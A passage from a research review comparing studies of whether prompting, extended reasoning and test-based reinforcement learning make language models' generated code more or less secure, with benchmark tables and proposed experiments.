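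False warnings also did less harm when they came during reasoning than when they came afterwards. Han and colleagues deliberately wrote bad rules for 15 tasks that the models already solved securely. The share of broken programs rose by at most 4.0 points with SecReason, compared with up to 10.7 when the warning came afterwards. In the traces they examined, the model rejected a false warning in the middle of its reasoning 45% of the time. When the false warning arrived as a new message, the model accepted it 75% of the time and tried to remove harmless code.

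SecReason's failures suggest that the loss of correctness is often real. Of 110 runs that ended without a working program, 67 produced code that did not compile, mostly because the model called a function that the available library lacked or used the library incorrectly. The step-by-step prompts in the Rust cryptography experiment caused the same kind of failure. Another 31 runs produced programs that compiled but failed functional tests because the new defence had bugs or rejected legitimate input. The remaining 12 used up their tokens while the model was still reasoning. Security instructions can therefore push a model towards functions it uses less reliably, as well as make its code stricter.

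### Supplying the defences in the prompt

Most programmers can change only the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Kharma, Alkhanafseh and colleagues, 2026) proposes mitigation-aware chain of thought (MA-CoT), a method that adds the relevant defences to the prompt. First, a language model sorts the task into categories such as networking or input validation. The system then retrieves defences for those categories from a prepared collection and combines them with general security rules and a checklist for the programming language. For encryption, the prompt includes a specific modern method and instructions for generating the nonce.

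Kharma and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 200 tasks in each of three languages, with one attempt per task. They also used LLMSecEval, the set of 150 tasks that Tony and colleagues had used. The table shows how many vulnerabilities SonarQube found for the three models combined.

| Tasks | Plain request | "Write secure code" | Step by step, including security | MA-CoT |
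|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, C | 52 | 63 | 67 | 31 |
| 200 tasks, Java | 27 | 22 | 21 | 4 |
| 200 tasks, Python | 13 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| 200 tasks, total | 92 | 100 | 98 | 39 |
| LLMSecEval, total | 73 | 54 | 34 | 4 |

MA-CoT had the fewest findings on both sets. The biggest reductions in C were in missing certificate checks, from 25 to 6, and weak cryptography, from 12 to 2. The models could evidently write the safer versions. But MA-CoT had named the defences, so the result is little evidence of whether the models would have found them through reasoning alone.

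The two general security prompts look much better on LLMSecEval than on the main set only because of Claude's Java programs, which account for 46 of the 73 findings under the plain request. Without those programs, the counts are 27 for the plain request, 26 for "write secure code", 28 for the step-by-step prompt and 2 for MA-CoT.

Kharma and colleagues conclude from the C results that step-by-step reasoning without concrete security knowledge can make code less secure, although their step-by-step prompt did ask the model to identify security considerations. Most of the increase in reported problems comes from a defence that the plain programs never attempted. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 and Claude often tried to erase passwords and keys from memory after use, but they used a function that a compiler may remove because it appears to have no effect. SonarQube reported this 13 times.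 It reported no such problem in the plain programs because they left the secrets in memory, which it doesn't flag. Without these findings, the count for C is 54 with the step-by-step prompt and 52 without it.

The counts also don't show whether the programs worked, and code that fails or leaves out risky functions can produce fewer findings. On BaxBench, naming the flaws made working code safer for every model in the table above but lowered the functional rate. Kharma and colleagues would need to run functional tests on the same programs to know how many of the 53 findings that MA-CoT eliminated on the main set disappeared from code that still worked.

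## Explanations for why reasoning may miss security flaws

The experiments with reminders suggest that models often leave out defences they know how to write. Researchers have offered several explanations for why reasoning alone doesn't lead models to include them, and most of these explanations can be tested against existing results. Good evidence also supports the opposite view, that reasoning makes code safer.

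### Reasoning follows the request

Models may miss security flaws because a programmer describes what a function should do without mentioning attackers, and the model reasons mainly about the cases that description raises. Longer reasoning then covers more of those cases but few attacks. If this is right, a general security reminder should help a great deal, because the model can already reason about attacks when prompted to. The reminder should also help reasoning models more than others, since they do more reasoning that it can redirect.

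Several results fit this explanation. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one added sentence nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate, and on BaxBench the reasoning models gained most from the general reminder. Saul, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *SCGAgent*, which used the 31 CWEval tasks in C with five programs per task. A sentence asking for secure code raised the joint rate by 7.7 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 for o4-mini, but by only about one point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they ran as a non-reasoning model. However, the two larger gains each amount to about a dozen programs out of 155, and o1, which also reasons, gained less than DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini.

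Other results don't fit this explanation well. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that a security prompt improved results by an average of only four percentage points. The prompt had no measurable effect on C programs that allocate memory, in which a very large requested size can overflow and leave the program with too little memory. Yet when five models reviewed vulnerable programs they had written, they detected the flaw in 70 of 89. *Broken by Default* attributes the failures to training data, since public C code rarely checks for this overflow. Most of the five models don't reason before answering, so a reasoning model might have made better use of the prompt. However, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, most of the working solutions that coding agents wrote for the SusVibes tasks were insecure even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

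A model may also need specific instructions for avoiding a flaw, not just a description of it. Saul and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet predict which flaws a task might lead to, then gave it either descriptions of those flaws or concrete coding rules for avoiding them, such as not calling functions that start a command shell. The descriptions left the joint rate almost unchanged, at 59.1% compared with 60.6% without them, while the rules raised it to 69.9%. Sonnet's predictions included the right flaw only 45% of the time, but both versions used the same predictions, so their accuracy does not explain why the rules worked better.

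### Training rewards passing tests

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the check consists only of functional tests, the email lookup earns the same score with or without the defence. Training then doesn't favour keeping the defence, and the model may learn to drop it if simpler code passes more reliably. The model could also learn to reason about whatever helps it pass tests and skip analysing attacks. If this explanation is right, training on functional tests alone will make working code less secure, and adding a security check to the score will prevent the loss.

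In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions on the code itself. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder using a score based on functional tests, a score from their own static analyser, or a combination of the two. They tested the models on SafeSQL, which has 85 database queries, and SecCodePLT+, which has 164 tasks involving a wider range of flaws.

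The table shows the effect of training on functional tests alone. Each cell gives the number of working programs in which the analyser found no flaw, out of all working programs. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Model size | SafeSQL, before → after | SecCodePLT+, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 17 of 35 (49%) → 2 of 66 (3%) | 6 of 21 (29%) → 14 of 120 (12%) |
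| 3 billion | 23 of 51 (45%) → 5 of 73 (7%) | 18 of 46 (39%) → 34 of 126 (27%) |
| 7 billion | 50 of 55 (91%) → 3 of 74 (4%) | 18 of 49 (37%) → 47 of 128 (37%) |

The SafeSQL results fit the strongest version of the tradeoff. After training, the largest model wrote 19 more working programs, but the number that were also secure fell from 50 to 3, so it went from almost always writing safe queries to almost never writing them. With the combined score, it wrote 73 working programs, only one fewer than after training without that score, and all 73 were secure by the same measure.

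The effect on security was milder on SecCodePLT+. The number of working and secure programs rose at every model size, and the largest model's conditional security rate did not change, so training on functional tests doesn't always erode security. One possible reason for the difference is that joining text is an easy way to build a database query with several optional filters, so this insecure habit may help a model pass the SafeSQL tests.

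The analyser may exaggerate the loss. Yao and colleagues designed it to miss as few flaws as possible, and it recognises defences using rough rules, so it probably flags some safe programs. It also supplied part of the combined score, so the models trained on that score were later evaluated with a measure they had trained on. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on functional tests plus the same kind of static-analysis score. Its training score kept rising while its joint rate on separate tests eventually fell. The same happened when a learned model supplied the security score. Scores from attacks run against the code were more reliable.

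The largest gap in the evidence is that neither study tested models that write long reasoning traces. Yao and colleagues show that test-based training can remove a defence from the code a model writes. Such training may also teach a reasoning model to stop reasoning about attacks, but that is conjecture.

Results from commercial models count against a strong form of this explanation. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest release in each of the seven model families they followed wrote more working and secure code than the first. If test-based training steadily eroded security and developers had used more of it over time, the trend should have gone the other way. However, developers rarely disclose what their training rewards, and they may have included security checks in those rewards.

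### Dangers lost between the reasoning and the code

A model can also identify an attack and still write code that is vulnerable to it. In the subdomain example, the model listed the dangerous characters, wrote a check that omitted two of them, and approved the draft. This probably happens because the model mainly reviews the cases the draft already handles and gets no outside evidence that it missed any. If so, showing the model a successful attack should help much more than having the code read a second time.

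Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write programs for the CWEval tasks and gave it five rounds to repair them, with one of four kinds of feedback. In their own system, FALCON, the model writes scripts that attack the program. FALCON runs the scripts, records the results, and uses a set of rules to decide whether an attack succeeded. The model judges unclear cases. It never saw CWEval's tests.

| Feedback between rounds | Change in the share the feedback judged secure (points) | Change in the actual joint rate (points) |
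|---|---|---|
| Results of attacks run against the program | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| Warnings from CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model's judgement from reading the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Security tests whose expected results a model wrote | +11.8 | −1.7 |

When a model judged the code by reading it, the programs appeared to improve with each round, but the joint rate did not rise. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 was right 61% of the time when it read the code and 88% when it read a record of what the code did under attack. A reasoning model that reviews its own draft can only read the code, so its review could plausibly fail in the same way.

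FALCON's feedback includes human expertise as well as the results of attacks. Le and colleagues wrote 21 rules describing what a successful attack looks like, and most of the judging relied on those rules. The gains were also much smaller in real projects. On SusVibes, across four models and three coding agents, FALCON raised the share of solutions that passed the security tests by three to five points, to at most 25.3%.

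These experiments show that self-review is weak, but they don't show that the model had already thought of the danger. Han and colleagues provide better evidence of that. They read the model's traces and found that it had identified the potential flaw in 72% of the failures that remained after a strict security prompt. Mahmud and colleagues offer weaker support, because their measure misses more than half of the security reasoning that human annotators marked.

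*SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, calls the general pattern a "knowledge–actuation gap". Models usually know the relevant security concepts, but they lose much of that knowledge when turning it into working code that resists attack. The survey argues that more security vocabulary won't close the gap in whole applications, which also depend on how well the model builds software. That fits the Rust experiment, in which models stated correct principles and then wrote programs that didn't compile.

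### Defences that stop only some attacks

A model's code may instead include the defence from its reasoning, but in a form that is too narrow. The added check stops a typical attack but lets a variant through. If this is common, vulnerable programs should usually contain a recognisable defence and pass many of their security tests.

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Its benchmark has 307 tasks described only in words, without the code skeleton that most benchmarks provide. Each task has about six functional and six security tests. The system runs each program and records which lines execute, then a small language model, GPT-5 nano, decides whether each attack succeeded. The model's verdicts on functional and security tests disagreed with human reviewers' in 36 of 307 cases.

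GPT-5 at medium effort passed 72.7% of individual security tests in Python. It passed every security test on only 34.5% of tasks, and every security and correctness test on 14.8%. No other model that answered directly, without a coding agent, did better on this last measure.

Patir and colleagues examined 30 failures by models that answered directly. Ten of the security failures involved input that the program should have controlled. In nine of those, the code included a guard, such as a pattern match, a type check, a length limit or a list of forbidden text. The guard looked reasonable but didn't cover the attack in the test. In two other failures, which involved dangerous library functions, the model had added protection in the wrong layer of the program.

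One program was supposed to restrict visitors to one folder. It used Python's `os.path.join` to attach the visitor's path to the folder's name, which works for ordinary file names. But if the visitor supplies a path that starts from the root of the disk, the function discards the folder's name and returns only the visitor's path. In the test, the program listed the contents of `/usr/bin`.

The functional failures had a different cause. In 14 of 15, the program returned its result in the wrong form, for example with extra formatting or the wrong type of error, rather than computing it incorrectly.

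Patir and colleagues also examined 30 failures by coding agents and found the same kinds of mistakes. The agents checked their code with tests they had written themselves. A partial guard passed those tests, so the agents left the guard unchanged. Most of their revisions dealt with servers that wouldn't start, missing imports and similar problems. More activity did not guarantee better code. With the same underlying model, GPT-5.4, the agent Codex reached a joint rate of 24.3% in Python and OpenHands reached 9.5%. Over half of OpenHands' actions were chores such as listing directories in an empty workspace.

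The researchers conclude that models know about security requirements but don't apply that knowledge thoroughly enough. The audit supports this for the twelve security failures it covers, but that is too few to show how common partial defences are. The test results also suggest that GPT-5's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, some of which may have had little defence at all. GPT-5 missed 27.3% of the security tests overall but passed every test on 34.5% of tasks. With about six tests per task, random misses would have lowered that second figure to roughly 15%.

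### Longer programs

More reasoning can lead a model to handle more cases and add more features. This makes the program longer, and each addition can introduce a flaw. If this explanation is right, programs should have more flaws in total but about the same number per line. If flaws per line also rise, something besides length must be making the code less secure.

Sonar's results for GPT-5 partly fit the explanation that longer code contains more vulnerabilities. From minimal to high reasoning effort, total vulnerabilities rose but vulnerabilities per line fell, so longer code could account for the whole increase. Between low and high effort, however, vulnerabilities per line also rose. Code length can't explain that rise, which might be due to chance.

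The explanation also assumes that added code is more likely to create a flaw than to prevent one, but many defences require extra code. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the secure reference solutions average 13.94 lines and the insecure ones 7.84. A reasoning model that added every missing check would write longer programs with fewer flaws. Wu and colleagues found that a larger share of the models' working programs were secure on the larger tasks, although those tasks also gave the models more freedom in design.

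A better test would let a model reason at length but limit the size of its final program. The shorter programs should be safer than unrestricted ones if program length causes the flaws, and less safe if the limit mainly removes checks.

### Losses that come from measurement

Some apparent losses of security come from unusable answers rather than insecure code, such as misplaced patches in A.S.E or answers that run out of tokens before the program is written. If unusable answers explain a loss, it should shrink when researchers count them separately from insecure ones. In A.S.E, the loss for the three Claude models largely disappeared when the two were separated.

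Security tests can also fail code that resists an attack. Wang and colleagues require a program to reject hostile input by raising one of a few accepted types of error. In one task, the model must write a function that lists the files in a folder, and a test uses a folder name that contains a command to delete a file. A program that ran no command and returned an empty list would have resisted the attack but failed the test. The instructions for this task do require an error when the function can't do its job, but in other tasks, such as the one with pickle data, the model has to guess that it should raise one. Patir and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting any response that stops the attack, whether the program rejects the input, cleans it or passes it to a safe library function.

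Such errors can also affect functional scores. Patir and colleagues checked 120 failed C++ programs by hand and found that 22 had failed only because the test environment lacked a library they used. If reasoning leads a model to choose more specialised libraries, it could look less correct for the same reason.

Measurement problems can't explain all the security flaws. If a program passes its functional tests but a real attack succeeds against it, the program is insecure regardless of the patch format or token budget. In their studies, Wu, Peng, Vero and their colleagues tested thousands of programs this way, and many failed.

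### The case that reasoning makes code safer

The opposing view is that reasoning lets a model draft code, look for mistakes and revise it before anyone uses it. The model can also consider several requirements together, so that a security check doesn't break a feature. If so, reasoning should help most with flaws the model can already recognize, and it should reduce the correctness lost when a prompt asks for security.

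The comparisons by Rawal and colleagues support this view. With thinking on, the conditional security rate rose for all five models they tested on single requests, and in its trace, Qwen3-8B added a second check after rereading the user's message. Han and colleagues found 45 traces in which a model repaired a vulnerable draft without help. On BaxBench, security reminders reduced correctness much less in reasoning models than in other models.

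Saul and colleagues tried to give a non-reasoning model similar advantages through a fixed procedure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a draft and functional tests, predicted likely flaws, and applied the relevant coding rules one at a time. After each change, it ran its tests and repaired either the code or the tests. Its joint rate rose from 60.6% to 75.5%, about the same as the 74.8% that o4-mini reached with a security reminder.

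In one example, Sonnet was asked to add a user's ID to a web address. Its first draft accepted almost any ID, which left it open to server-side request forgery. After reading a rule about checking input, Sonnet allowed only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. This was secure but rejected some legitimate IDs, and one of Sonnet's own tests failed. It then allowed a few other harmless characters, and the final version worked and was secure.

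Besides giving Sonnet time to think, the procedure included rules written by people and tests that ran the code. Compared with a simple security reminder, it lowered the joint rate by 7.8 points for GPT-4o and 5.1 points for o4-mini, apparently because the tests those models wrote were less reliable.

Patir and colleagues tested this more directly by running four models on their Python tasks at different reasoning settings. The last column is calculated from the other two.

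| Model and setting | Functional rate (%) | Joint rate (%) | Conditional security rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal → medium → high effort | 39.7 → 38.6 → 36.9 | 10.5 → 14.8 → 13.9 | 26 → 38 → 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking off → on | 34.5 → 33.9 | 10.5 → 10.2 | 30 → 30 |
| Nemotron Super 49B, thinking off → on | 19.2 → 23.5 | 4.2 → 6.1 | 22 → 26 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 31.1 → 23.0 | 8.3 → 5.5 | 27 → 24 |

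With more reasoning effort, GPT-5's working code was safer but slightly less of its code was correct, the opposite of the feared tradeoff. Nemotron improved on both measures, Opus hardly changed, and Qwen got worse on both. Each model wrote one program per task, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's joint rate at medium effort runs from 10.6% to 19.3%, so even GPT-5's gain could be partly due to chance.

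Patir and colleagues argue that extended thinking should have helped if models lacked security knowledge, and they take its failure to help as a sign that models use the knowledge they have inconsistently. This seems backwards, because thinking adds no new facts but gives a model more chance to use the ones it has. If inconsistent use were the main problem and reasoning worked as a review, thinking should have helped all four models. The mixed results suggest that some models review their code for security, while others mainly check that it works.

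None of these studies directly tests whether reasoning helps most with flaws the model knows. Researchers could first ask a model to find each type of flaw in finished programs, then measure whether reasoning reduces the types it recognises more than the others in its own code. Knowledge alone may not be enough, since models on BaxBench prevented log injection only when reminded about security.

### Which explanations can be true together

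Most of these explanations are compatible. Test-based training could explain why reasoning follows the stated request so closely. A model that loses track of a danger while writing code may produce only a partial defence, and a longer program gives it more places to lose track. The view that reasoning works as a review also fits with the others, since a review can catch only what the reviewer looks for. The evidence does rule out the claim that reasoning always helps or always harms, because the direction of the effect varies between models in the same experiment.

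The first two explanations are the hardest to separate, because in ordinary use security is missing from both the prompt and the training score. An experiment could separate them by training two copies of one reasoning model on the same tasks:

- For the first copy, every prompt asks for secure code, but the score counts only functional tests.
- For the second copy, no prompt mentions security, but the score also counts attacks run against the program.

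Researchers would then give both copies new tasks, with and without a security reminder, and include types of flaw that were absent from the training. If reasoning covers only what the prompt requests, both copies should write much safer code with the reminder than without it. If the training score matters more, the first copy should ignore the reminder, and the second should write secure code even without it. Comparing both copies with the original model, and checking how often their traces mention an attacker, would show whether training had changed the reasoning or only the code. Yao and colleagues have already built most of what this experiment needs, but they would have to start from a reasoning model and test the code with real attacks instead of a static analyser.
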